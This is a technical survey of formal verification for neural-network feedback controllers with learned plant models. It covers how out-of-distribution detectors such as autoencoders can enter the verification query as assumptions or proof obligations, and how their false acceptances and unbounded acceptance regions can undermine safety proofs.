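# Out-of-distribution detectors as constraints in the verification of neural closed loops with learned dynamics

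## Learned plant models and the role of a detector in a safety proof

A feedback controller repeatedly reads the state of a physical system, called the plant, and chooses an action. The controller and plant form a closed loop because each action changes the state on which the next action depends. A neural controller maps the state to an action, and a learned plant model, here a neural network trained on recorded transitions, predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Formally verifying such a loop means proving that no trajectory from a given set of starting states reaches an unsafe state, such as a collision. The proof covers all of the infinitely many starting states in the set, whereas testing covers only those tried.

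The proof is about the two networks, though, and only indirectly about the plant. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained controllers for lane following and drone flight whose safety they could prove over a fixed number of steps. They assume that the plant is a ReLU network (each hidden neuron outputs its weighted input sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise) and that the verifier knows this network. Under that assumption, proving the model safe also proves the plant safe. A network fitted to data only approximates the plant, and it is least accurate where the data are sparse. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) introduced *MOReL*, a method for learning a control policy from a fixed set of recordings. They explain that a planner that trusts a learned model everywhere may overestimate rewards in unfamiliar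 regions and settle on a poor policy, a failure known as model exploitation.

Two approaches work without a detector, but their limits explain the interest in using one. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) assume that the plant obeys $\dot x = A\,Z(x,u)$, with a known library of functions $Z$ and an unknown matrix $A$. Clean and sufficiently rich data then determine $A$ exactly, so a stability proof on the identified model holds for the plant. For perturbed data, they derive conditions that cover every model consistent with the measurements. A general neural plant model has no such library. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) instead enlarge the set of possible next states to account for modelling error. This requires a bound on the error, which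 nobody can provide far from the training data.

The proposal is therefore to add a detector, another model that scores how much an input differs from the training data and accepts the input if the score is below a threshold. The set of all accepted inputs is the acceptance region, and the hope is that the learned plant model can be trusted there.

### The unrolled query

Let $\pi$ be the controller, $F$ the learned plant model, $X_0$ the set of starting states and $B$ the set of unsafe states. For a horizon of $T$ steps, the verification query asks whether states $x_0,\dots,x_T$ and actions $u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}$ exist with

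$$x_0 \in X_0,\qquad u_t=\pi(x_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=F(x_t,u_t)\quad (t=0,\dots,T-1),\qquad x_T\in B .$$

The query describes the failure. If a solver finds values that satisfy it, they form a counterexample consisting of a concrete starting state and the path from there into $B$. If the solver shows that no such values exist, it returns "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT), and that result is the proof.

The unrolled loop contains $T$ copies of each network and behaves like one very deep network from $x_0$ to $x_T$. With ReLU networks it is piecewise affine, meaning that its domain splits into finitely many regions and the function is linear plus a constant on each. A trajectory can enter the unsafe set and leave it by step $T$, so a full safety claim needs the query for every horizon from 1 to $T$. Wu and colleagues check every step for this reason.

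Given a set of safe states that contains $X_0$, a solver can prove the loop safe over an unlimited horizon by proving that one step from any state in the set ends inside the set. Such a set is called forward invariant. Wu and colleagues report that controllers with a forward invariant set of safe states have been extremely hard to obtain beyond the simplest dynamics, and they use finite horizons instead.

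### How solvers answer it

Complete solvers either find a counterexample or prove that there is none, given enough time. One family is SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which handle logical combinations of arithmetic constraints. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) encodes each ReLU neuron with a variable $Y$ for its weighted input sum and a variable $X$ for its output, constrained so that $Y\le 0$ implies $X=0$ and $Y>0$ implies $X=Y$. Once the solver has picked one case for every neuron, only linear constraints remain, which are easy to solve. If they conflict, the solver tries another combination. Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a binary variable $b$ per neuron. Given bounds $l\le Y\le h$ with $l<0<h$, the four inequalities $X\ge 0$, $X\ge Y$, $X\le hb$ and $X\le Y-l(1-b)$ force $X=Y$ when $b=1$ and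 $X=0$ when $b=0$. In the worst case the number of combinations doubles with each neuron, and unrolling multiplies the number of neurons by $T$. Smooth functions such as tanh or sine need a different kind of SMT solver that works with intervals. Hu and colleagues use such a solver, which requires them to confine the proof to a bounded domain.

Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. It pushes a whole set of states, usually a box, through the network layer by layer and computes an enclosure of all possible outputs. If the enclosure after $t$ steps misses the unsafe set, the loop is safe at step $t$. If it touches the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may be due only to looseness in the enclosure. This looseness builds up in a loop. Suppose the plant is $x'=x+u$, the controller is $u=-0.5x$, and the state starts in $[-1,1]$. The true next states fill $[-0.5,0.5]$,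 but a method that bounds the action separately gets $u\in[-0.5,0.5]$ and hence $x'\in[-1.5,1.5]$, so the enclosure grows even though the true set shrinks. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) attributes conservatism to methods that, as in this example, let the controller output its extreme values at every state. Better tools keep linear relations between inputs and outputs. They also split the starting box and bound each part again, which is called branch and bound. Wu and colleagues use one such toolbox, α,β-CROWN, as do Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*. Wu and colleagues still find that the bounds loosen as the horizon grows if the splitting budget is fixed.

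The choice of solver often determines whether a proof is practical. On one small controller, Julian and Kochenderfer measured run times of about a minute for an interval method and about 16 hours for an SMT solver.

### What a detector scores

Three types of detector recur in the verification literature. Each accepts an input $z$ when its score $s(z)\le\tau$ for some threshold $\tau$, but the types use different scores.

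An autoencoder $g$ compresses its input $z$ and rebuilds it. Its score is the reconstruction error $\lVert z-g(z)\rVert$, the distance between the input and the rebuilt copy. The network is meant to learn to copy only what it saw in training.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $h$ that maps the data distribution to a simple one, such as a Gaussian, with density $p_0$. The density at a point $z$ is then $p(z)=p_0(h(z))\,\lvert\det J_h(z)\rvert$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of $h$. The score is $-\log p(z)$, so the acceptance region is the set of points whose density exceeds a threshold, called an upper density level set. The threshold is often chosen so that this set contains a given share of the probability, such as 95%.

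A one-class classifier is trained only on normal data and learns a boundary around them. A common score is the distance from the input's learned features to a fixed centre. The boundary is then a radius around that centre, and the classifier accepts inputs whose features fall within it.

Detectors in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns actions from rewards, tend to use a different score, the disagreement among several plant models trained on the same data. The detector rejects an input when the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes for MOReL. Disagreement is a closer measure of model error than distance from the data, but the verification query must encode every network in the ensemble.

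All of these scores are substitutes for the kind of detector a safety proof needs. Kidambi and colleagues define one in theory, which accepts a state-action pair only if the learned and true distributions of the next state are guaranteed to differ by at most a stated amount $\alpha$. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), who use a flow as their density model in *Lyapunov Density Models*, concede that resemblance to the training data does not guarantee an accurate prediction. The dynamics can change sharply within a dense region of data, for example when a tyre loses grip, and a smooth network may average the change away.

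Whichever score it uses, the detector should take the pair $z=(x,u)$ as input, because the plant model does. A driving log may contain thousands of states at motorway speed but no hard turns at that speed. If the controller commands a hard turn at that speed, a detector trained only on states still accepts the state, and $F$ has to extrapolate.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, add a reason that concerns the model's output. They trained a model on images of a simple simulated car, with no data on the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When they rolled the model forward into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A detector that scored only predicted states would have accepted this prediction, because the predicted state looked ordinary and only the transition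 to it was anomalous. Their model works on compressed camera images, where generative networks tend to map unfamiliar inputs to familiar outputs. A plant model with a few physical variables may do this less often, but nothing rules it out.

With a fixed controller, the action is a function of the state, so the score becomes $s(x,\pi(x))$ and one can draw the acceptance region in state space. This region depends on the controller, and the engineer has to redraw it after retraining. The detector does not need to accept the last state $x_T$, because the plant model never takes it as input.

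### Assumption or proof obligation

A detector can enter the verification in two ways, and they support very different claims.

Used as an assumption, the detector adds the constraint

$$s(x_t,u_t)\le\tau\qquad\text{for } t=0,\dots,T-1$$

to the unrolled query. The solver now looks only for unsafe trajectories that the detector accepts at every step. Xie and colleagues write the same idea for a single network and a single input: if the reconstruction error is at most $\varepsilon$, then the property holds. An UNSAT answer gives a conditional guarantee: every modelled trajectory that stays accepted up to step $T$ ends outside $B$. Extra constraints can only remove counterexamples, so this use never turns a provable property into an unprovable one, whatever it does to the running time.

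When the detector is used as a proof obligation, the verifier checks it in a separate query. The safety query omits the acceptance constraint, and for each $t<T$ the verifier must also show that no trajectory from $X_0$ reaches a pair with $s(x_t,u_t)>\tau$. This is harder to prove but gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose that $F$ matches the plant exactly on the acceptance region. The real and modelled trajectories start at the same state and coincide for as long as each pair is accepted. If the verifier has proved that every pair is accepted, they coincide through step $T$, and the safety of the model carries over to the plant without a condition on the trajectory. If $F$ is only accurate to within some error bound, the verifier has to enlarge the reachable set by that bound at each step, as Julian and Kochenderfer do, and then prove acceptance for the enlarged set.

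Kidambi and colleagues add an artificial state called HALT to the learned model and send every state-action pair the detector rejects there permanently. HALT carries a large penalty, so the planner learns to avoid it. If a verifier counts HALT as unsafe, the detector becomes a proof obligation, because the verifier must show that the closed loop never reaches a rejected pair. If it counts HALT as harmless, the detector becomes an assumption, and the proof ignores trajectories that leave the data. With the penalty and a known distribution of starting states, the true performance of any policy is at least its performance in the penalised model minus $\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\alpha$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the rewards, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the model error on accepted pairs. The bound has no term for rejected pairs. It is a bound on expected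 reward, which is weaker than a safety proof, but a proof that counts HALT as unsafe likewise needs the model to be accurate only on accepted pairs.

When the detector is an assumption, raising its threshold $\tau$ admits more trajectories, so the proof covers more but is harder to obtain. When the detector is an obligation, raising $\tau$ makes acceptance easier to prove but extends trust in $F$ further from the data. With bound propagation, a verifier may discard a box under the assumption only if the lower bound of the score over the whole box exceeds $\tau$, whereas discharging the obligation requires the upper bound to be at most $\tau$.

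Kang and colleagues show that a controller can pick an action the detector accepts at every step and still reach a state from which no accepted action exists. To keep the controller out of such states, they use a function $G$ on state-action pairs. It satisfies $G(x,u)\ge-\log p(x,u)$ everywhere, and from every pair there is a next action for which $G$ does not increase. The controller can therefore remain forever in the set of pairs with $G\le-\log c$, where the density $p$ is at least $c$.

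The size of this set depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues give the example of a system that spirals outward when left alone. Recordings of random actions around zero leave only a tiny set at high density, while recordings of a noisy stabilising controller keep most of the dense region. In practice, Kang and colleagues learn $G$ from the same recordings as everything else, so it can have the same gaps.

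### What the detector's errors do to a conditional proof

False acceptance means that the detector accepts an input unlike the training data. When a query uses the detector as an assumption, the plant model may wrongly predict a harmless next state at the accepted point where the real plant would crash, as with the simulated car that jumped out of the forbidden region. The solver then reports UNSAT, and the proof is wrong about the real plant. The model may also predict a crash that the real plant would never produce, in which case the solver returns a spurious counterexample. An engineer can expose a spurious counterexample by replaying it on the plant or in a good simulator, but a false proof includes no trajectory to replay.

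A detector's average error rate is a poor measure of either risk, because a solver searches every point of the acceptance region and even a small region of errors can change the result. The best evidence of how readily such a search finds inputs unlike the data comes from images. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that computes waypoints from camera images. They report that verification over all possible pixel values always produced counterexamples that experts rejected, such as images without texture. A plant state with six or ten variables allows far fewer unrealistic inputs than an image with a million pixels, but it still allows combinations of speed, angle and action that no recording contains.

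A false rejection occurs when the detector rejects an input that the training data cover. Real trajectories through that input then fall outside the guarantee, and no counterexample will reveal them. Cheng and colleagues analyze this effect for a learned classifier that decides which images belong in the proof. If the classifier wrongly excludes a share $q$ of all inputs, only a statistical guarantee with probability $1-q$ remains, and it requires all the training data to be safe.

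In a closed loop, the loss from false rejections adds up because a single rejected step removes the rest of the trajectory. If each step has a 1% chance of false rejection, a 50-step trajectory has between a 1% and a 50% chance of being cut short, and about 39% if the errors are independent. Successive states of a plant are strongly dependent, so the loss has to be measured on whole trajectories. Seo and colleagues calibrate their threshold on whole trajectories from held-out recordings and obtain a bound on how often the detector rejects familiar transitions. They get no matching bound on false acceptance, because nobody has a representative sample of the transitions missing from the recordings.

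Making the detector a proof obligation means that a false rejection can now block the proof of a safe loop, which is inconvenient but visible. A false acceptance still allows the proof to rely on a wrong model.

### An empty guarantee

The most serious defect of treating the detector as an assumption can appear even when the plant model is perfect. Suppose the controller and model together give $x'=1.5x$, the loop starts in $[0.8,1]$, the detector accepts a state if $|x|\le1.1$, and states with $x\ge2$ are unsafe.

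| Step | States reached | Accepted | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1 | all | none |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1.5 | none | none |
| 2 | 1.8 to 2.25 | none | those that started at $x_0\ge 2/2.25$, about 0.89 |
| 3 | 2.7 to 3.375 | none | all |

A start at 0.9, for instance, leads to 1.35 and then to 2.025, and by step 3 every trajectory is unsafe. Yet the query for $T=2$ is UNSAT, because it requires $|x_1|\le1.1$, hence $x_0\le0.733$, and no starting state is that small. Every longer horizon is also UNSAT, because each query includes the same constraint on $x_1$. The solver has proved that all accepted trajectories are safe, which is vacuously true because no trajectory is accepted.

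Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, mention a similar extreme at run time, where a monitor so strict that it warns on every input makes the network under it safe but its performance useless. That monitor at least intervenes, whereas a detector that exists only in the verification query cannot stop the plant from moving to 2.025.

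The guarantee is empty if no accepted trajectory of length $T$ exists. A quick test for this is to remove the unsafe set from the query and search for any accepted trajectory of that length. Finding one doesn't show that the guarantee covers much of the starting set. If the loop starts in $[0.7,1]$ instead, then for $T=2$, starts between 0.7 and 0.733 now stay accepted and safe. The loop therefore passes the test, but the guarantee covers only a ninth of the starting interval, and more than a third of that interval leads to an unsafe state at step 2.

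One sound repair is to also prove that the detector accepts every state the loop reaches. In the example, the verifier searches for a start in $[0.8,1]$ that leads to a rejected state. It finds 0.8, whose successor 1.2 is rejected, so the proof correctly fails. With a better controller that turns the loop into $x'=0.9x$, the interval $[-1,1]$ maps into itself and lies inside the acceptance region, so a one-step proof establishes both acceptance and safety for all time.

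The other repair is to run the detector on the real plant and hand control to a fallback when it rejects. Cheng and colleagues similarly make their proof conditional. They verify the network only for neuron values within the range seen in training, such as −0.1 to 0.6 for one neuron, and have a monitor raise a warning when a value leaves that range. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive the condition from the safety property instead of the data. They compute the weakest assumption on the outputs of a perception network under which the whole system is safe, and reuse it as a monitor.

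A warning alone does not keep the plant safe. In the example, it would come at step 1, when the state is between 1.2 and 1.5 and may be one step from the unsafe set. The fallback would have to recover the plant from a region where the learned model can't be relied on, so its safety must be established without that model, for example through a mechanical stop or a simple controller verified on a conservative physical model. An earlier warning makes recovery easier. Seo and colleagues count rejected transitions as failures when they compute their fallback policy, and their filter overrides the task controller as soon as the predicted next state comes too close to a known failure or a rejection. They tested this on a robot arm and claim no formal guarantee for it. If the fallback has its own safety proof, a false rejection reduces performance but no longer leaves the plant unprotected. A false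 acceptance still passes both the query and the monitor.

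## Autoencoder reconstruction error as a condition in the query: Neuro-Symbolic Verification (2022)

The rate of false acceptances depends on the detector. An autoencoder is among the easiest detectors to write into a query, and Xie and colleagues did this for image classifiers. Their experiments involve no plant or feedback loop, so any conclusion about control is an extrapolation.

An engineer may want to prove that a car's network brakes whenever a stop sign is in view, but nobody can define in terms of pixels which images contain a stop sign. Xie and colleagues propose training a second network $g$, which they call a specification network, to recognise stop signs. The property to prove is then that the driving network $f$ outputs "decelerate" whenever $g(x)$ is "yes". The proof is relative to $g$, so it does not cover any sign that $g$ misses.

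An autoencoder can also serve as a specification network, one that captures what the training data look like. Xie and colleagues advise training a specification network on different data from the network under verification, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. That advice is hard to follow for a plant, because the recordings are often the only data available, and a detector trained on them has the same gaps as the plant model.

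Xie and colleagues write properties in a small language, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL). Each property has a condition on the inputs, a list of network evaluations, and a condition on inputs and outputs together. With an autoencoder $g$ it reads

$$\{\text{true}\}\quad y\leftarrow f(x)\,\wedge\, z\leftarrow g(x)\quad \{\lVert x-z\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\rightarrow\;P(x,y)\},$$

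where the maximum norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in any single coordinate and $P$ is the property of interest. This is the detector as assumption.

The version they tested, property P2, concerns a classifier with $k$ classes and one chosen class $c$:

$$\bigl(\lVert x-z\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\wedge\;\arg\max y=c\bigr)\;\rightarrow\; y_c-\tfrac1k\sum_{j\ne c}y_j>\delta .$$

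The left side of the last inequality is their measure of confidence. They describe P2 as the claim that the classifier labels in-distribution inputs correctly and with high confidence, but the formula contains no true label, so it does not require the label to be correct. It only requires a wide margin whenever the classifier picks class $c$ for an accepted image.

### From the property to linear constraints

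The solver receives the negation of the property. For P2, this is a conjunction of the equations of both networks, the acceptance condition, the constraint $\arg\max y=c$, and the constraint that confidence is at most $\delta$. Both networks use the ReLU encoding described earlier and share the input variables $x$.

A small example shows the encoding at work. Suppose a car measures its speed with two sensors, and in the training data the readings agree and run from 10 to 30 m/s. The data form a line segment from $(10,10)$ to $(30,30)$, and an autoencoder with a single hidden ReLU neuron can copy them perfectly. Its constraints are

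$$Y=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2,\qquad Y\le0\rightarrow X=0,\qquad Y>0\rightarrow X=Y,\qquad z_1=X,\qquad z_2=X,$$

and the acceptance condition is

$$x_1-z_1\le\varepsilon,\qquad z_1-x_1\le\varepsilon,\qquad x_2-z_2\le\varepsilon,\qquad z_2-x_2\le\varepsilon .$$

The maximum norm is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when every coordinate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so $n$ inputs give $2n$ linear inequalities, or 392 for a 14×14-pixel image and 512 for a 16×16 one. All of them must hold at once, so they add no cases for the solver to try. The detector adds solving time mainly through the ReLU neurons inside $g$.

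Rejection is harder to express because it is a disjunction: the detector rejects an input if at least one of the $2n$ inequalities fails. An engineer who uses the detector as a proof obligation needs this constraint, because the solver must search for a reachable input that the detector rejects. The engineer can run $2n$ separate queries, each with one inequality reversed, and require UNSAT from all of them. For a plant with six state variables and two actions, that means 16 queries per time step.

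Bound propagation can prove acceptance for a whole set of inputs at once. Pal and Johnson (2022), in *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, did an early version of the necessary calculation for an autoencoder that cleans a sensor signal of 100 samples before a controller uses it. They let a spike of varying size enter at one sample and enclosed all possible reconstructions. The enclosure stayed within ±0.0389 of the clean signal at all 100 samples and within ±0.0233 at 95 of them. Proving acceptance requires a bound on $x-g(x)$, the difference between the input and its reconstruction. Both terms vary, so bounding them separately is as loose as bounding state and action separately in a closed loop, and a useful method has to track how $g(x)$ changes with $x$.

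With squared error, the condition $\sum_i(x_i-z_i)^2\le\tau$ contains products of variables, which a solver limited to linear constraints and ReLU cases cannot handle. Some mixed-integer solvers accept the condition because it is convex, but its negation is not convex and is harder to handle. This matters in practice because squared error is a standard score. The autoencoder detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, applies it to a state, a transition or a window of a trajectory.

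An engineer can keep the query linear by replacing the squared error with the maximum norm and adjusting the threshold. If the squared errors sum to at most $\tau$, no single error exceeds $\sqrt\tau$, so a proof with $\varepsilon=\sqrt\tau$ covers every input that the squared-error detector accepts. If the query must instead prove that the detector accepts an input, the safe choice is $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\tau/n}$, since the squares of $n$ errors of at most that size sum to at most $\tau$. The two thresholds differ by a factor of $\sqrt n$, which is about 2.8 for eight inputs and 14 for 196 pixels.

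Theorem 1 of the paper contains a misprint. It states that $f$ satisfies the property if and only if $\neg\psi$ is satisfiable, where $\psi$ is the full condition. The correct word is "unsatisfiable", because the same sentence equates this with $\psi$ being valid, and the next sentence describes how to obtain a violating input from any assignment that satisfies $\neg\psi$.

To implement this, Xie and colleagues extended Marabou, a constraint solver for neural networks. They added an input format for several networks, a record of which variable belongs to which network, and counterexample reports covering several networks. They made no substantial changes to the solver's core. A query could include a learned controller, plant model and detector in the same way, provided that all three are ReLU networks.

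### What the experiment measured

Xie and colleagues used the handwritten digits of MNIST and the first ten classes of a German traffic sign benchmark. Besides P2, they tested two properties without an autoencoder. P1 requires the classifier to output a class whenever a specialised recogniser detects that class, and P3 requires two networks to give nearly the same output. For P2 they shrank the digits to 14×14 pixels and the signs to 16×16 to keep verification tractable. They tried ten values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.14 and twenty values of $\delta$ from 1 to 20. Across both datasets, with five repetitions on differently trained networks, this gave $5\cdot2\cdot(10+200+10)=2{,}200$ tasks, 2,000 of them for P2. Each task had a limit of 1,800 seconds on a laptop processor.

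Every P2 task ended in a counterexample, so the experiment never proved a property conditional on an autoencoder. Xie and colleagues point out that they did not train the networks to satisfy the properties.

The recorded times measure only how quickly the solver found a violation, so they don't show how long a proof would take. A counterexample requires only one workable combination of ReLU cases, but to prove the property the solver must exclude all of them. The classifier and the autoencoder had ten hidden neurons each, so in the worst case a proof means excluding $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations for the classifier alone and $2^{20}$, about a million, with the detector. In practice solvers discard most combinations early, and the acceptance condition might even help by cutting off branches, so the detector's net effect on proof time is unknown.

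The closest evidence on proofs is that the solver proved P1 on the traffic signs in every case. The two networks had 51 hidden neurons in total, so proofs over two small networks at once are feasible. However, the condition was a yes/no output, and the result would also be UNSAT if the recogniser never output yes. Xie and colleagues suspect that the solver succeeded because the images had low resolution.

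They also compared counterexamples with and without the autoencoder condition. Without it, the violating MNIST images were often random noise, and none they could find looked close to a real digit. With it, the two counterexamples they display look far more like digits. This is good evidence that the detector removes the worst of the noise. But they show only selected pictures and report no count, so the evidence about false acceptance is weak.

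The detector could wrongly reject many genuine images. It rejects an image if even one of the 196 pixels is reconstructed with an error above the tolerance, and ten hidden neurons cannot preserve every detail of a digit. The tolerance is 0.14, which may well be too strict if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Xie and colleagues do not report how many test images their detector accepts, which would be the simplest check on how much the property covers.

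### How far the acceptance region extends

As printed, P2 has the input condition "true", so only the autoencoder keeps the pixel values within a sensible range. The speed example shows that an autoencoder can do this badly. When $x_1+x_2>0$, both outputs equal the mean of the two readings, so the error in each coordinate is $\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the detector accepts any two such readings that differ by at most 1 m/s, whatever the speed. The autoencoder has learned that the sensors agree but not the range of speeds in the data, so it copies $(300,300)$ with zero error, although the data stop at 30.

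The ReLU stops this behaviour only for negative speeds. A linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU, reconstructs the whole infinite line through the segment. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove the general case, building on work from 1988. A linear autoencoder with $d$ latent variables (the numbers in its compressed code), trained to the global optimum on data centred at zero, maps a row vector $x$ to $xVV^\top$. The $d$ columns of $V$ are the main directions of variation in the data, at right angles to each other and of length one, so that $V^\top V=I$. Take any point $a=cV^\top$. Then

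$$aVV^\top=cV^\top VV^\top=cV^\top=a,$$

so its error is zero. The coefficients $c$ can be as large as one likes, and moving outward from the edge of the projected data takes $a$ arbitrarily far from every training point. With bias terms the same holds around the mean of the data. For any positive $\varepsilon$ the acceptance region is therefore an infinite tube.

For ReLU networks the outcome depends on the weights. As Zhou (2022) notes in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a ReLU autoencoder is piecewise affine, with $g(x)=\Gamma x+B$ on each region for some matrix $\Gamma$ and vector $B$. Far enough along any ray $x=p+tv$, no neuron switches any more, and the error becomes

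$$x-g(x)=(I-\Gamma)p-B+t\,(I-\Gamma)v .$$

The detector accepts the ray to infinity only if $\Gamma v=v$ and the constant part is at most $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate. Because there are finitely many regions, the acceptance region is unbounded exactly when such a ray exists.

Training rarely makes $\Gamma v$ exactly equal to $v$. Bouman and Heskes likewise expect a mismatch between encoder and decoder to limit how far the low-error area extends in practice, but it can still extend far beyond the data. If the data span −1 to 1 and the error grows from zero by 0.01 for each unit beyond the edge, a detector with $\varepsilon=0.1$ accepts points up to ten units outside, five times the width of the data.

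In a closed-loop query, the starting set bounds $x_0$, and continuous networks can reach only a bounded set in $T$ steps, so the solver can't go directly to 300 m/s. The risk is that the loop accelerates steadily and the detector keeps accepting its states as they leave the training data, when it should reject them.

Limiting each coordinate to the range between its smallest and largest recorded values bounds the region and adds another $2n$ linear inequalities. Mixed-integer encodings need finite bounds for each neuron, so they often include such limits even when nobody intended them as part of the detector. The limits then affect what the proof covers, so the stated result should include them.

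### Evidence from trained autoencoders

Bouman and Heskes tested whether the problem occurs outside the proofs. Their experiments on two-dimensional data are the closest to plant states. They drew 100 points from a bell-shaped cluster, from each of two clusters, or from a noisy parabola, and trained autoencoders with five neurons on either side of a one-neuron bottleneck. With ReLU neurons and the single cluster, the mean squared error was below 0.1 in an area well outside the data, and lower there than in much of the area the data occupied. With the parabola, the low-error area also extended linearly beyond the data, including when they used a much larger network. With two clusters, the autoencoder also reconstructed points in the empty space between them.

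Limits on each coordinate don't prevent that last failure, because the gap between the clusters lies within those limits. For a plant, the clusters could be two operating modes, such as a drone's hover and cruise, with no recordings of the transition. A controller that switches from one mode to the other would take the plant through states that the detector accepts but that are missing from the plant model's training data.

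Smooth sigmoid neurons did better. A sigmoid levels off for large inputs, so the low-error area around a single cluster ended where the data ended. Two clusters still produced a band of low error between them. However, the encoding used by Xie and colleagues does not apply to sigmoids because it requires piecewise affine neurons, which are the easiest to verify exactly but extrapolate the worst.

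Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent variables on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. They then used the decoder as a generator, searching the latent plane for points whose decoded images the network reconstructed well. One such image resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A network trained on 0 and 1 gave a similar result, with errors of 0.022 and 1.61.

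The problem arose only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random seed. In some cases, low-error regions disappeared in one round of training and returned in the next. One suspicious region turned out to contain slanted but genuine images of the digit 1. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for anomalies that the autoencoder reconstructs well, using gradient methods when the latent space is large. A complete solver can search exhaustively for an accepted input outside the recorded range of one coordinate. The query for this search contains a single copy of $g$ and no plant or controller, so it is far smaller than the safety query.

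### Repairs, and what they cost in a query

Many of the proposed repairs restrict the latent code. An early example, *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018), adds to the reconstruction error the distance of the code from the average training code, scaled by how much the codes vary in each direction. Zhou justifies such a term by arguing that reconstruction error is a valid measure only if the code lies in the range of codes that the training data produce. Within that range, a good decoder turns the code into something that resembles the data, so an unfamiliar input shows a large error. Outside it, the autoencoder can copy an unfamiliar input perfectly, as a network without bias terms does with an all-black image.

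The scaled distance is quadratic, but a verifier can instead limit each latent variable separately, which adds $2d$ linear inequalities for $d$ latent variables. These limits guarantee a bounded acceptance region, because a continuous decoder maps a bounded set of codes to a bounded set of outputs and every accepted input lies within $\varepsilon$ of such an output. In the speed example, limiting the hidden neuron to $10\le X\le30$ leaves only points within 0.5 m/s of the original segment in each coordinate. If the autoencoder is already in the query, this repair adds the least computation, but it doesn't exclude gaps between clusters, because their codes lie within the limits. Bouman and Heskes also caution that anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data, so distance in the latent space does not always reveal them.

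Choosing how tightly to compress is difficult without examples of anomalies. In *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*, Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) compared variational autoencoders, whose codes are random variables held close to a fixed distribution. The more constrained models detected anomalies better but reconstructed normal data worse. An engineer who picks the model with the lowest reconstruction error on normal data may therefore pick a poor detector.

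Other repairs change the training so that the error rises away from the data. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, respond directly to Bouman and Heskes. They picture normal data as several flat pieces, such as two lines crossing in a plane. A linear autoencoder that copies both lines must copy the entire plane, including points on neither line. Too narrow a bottleneck has the opposite effect and drops directions that belong to only one piece, so the error rises on normal data. Their training method takes a normal sample $s$, perturbs it to $\tilde s$, and penalises the reconstruction $\hat s$ of the perturbed sample by

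$$d(\hat s,s)+\max\{0,\;\alpha\,d(\tilde s,s)-d(\hat s,\tilde s)\}.$$

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean sample, and the second pushes it away from the perturbed one.

Yamaç and colleagues measured the result by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random anomaly has a higher error than a random normal sample. Their reproduction of the network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 scored 0.866. Widening the bottleneck from two to nine latent variables raised this to 0.893, and the new training added only 0.004. They reached 0.929 with a second autoencoder inside the latent space and further regularisation.

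The gains were much larger on photographs with blur, rain or underwater distortion, where the average rose to 0.929 from 0.504 for a plain autoencoder, which was no better than chance. The plain autoencoder reconstructed blurred pictures almost as accurately as sharp ones. A variational autoencoder reconstructed blurred pictures more accurately than sharp ones, so its score wrongly ranked the sharp ones as more anomalous.

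This training has an advantage for a verifier because it changes only the weights and keeps the encoding the same size, whereas the second autoencoder adds neurons. But the guarantee Yamaç and colleagues prove holds only near the perturbations they sampled, and a detector with an average of 0.929 still accepts many anomalies that a solver could find. A plant with a few variables is an easier case than an image, since samples can cover a box of eight dimensions far better than one of 196. None of these papers tests the training on control data.

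A normalized autoencoder treats the error as the energy of a probability distribution, so probability is high where the error is low. Since total probability is fixed, low error far from the data lowers the probability assigned to the data. *NAE, Statistically* (2026), which applies the method to particle physics, describes how training searches for such regions with short random walks in the latent space. These walks can miss a region that a solver will find. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) also aims for an error that rises wherever the training data become rarer.

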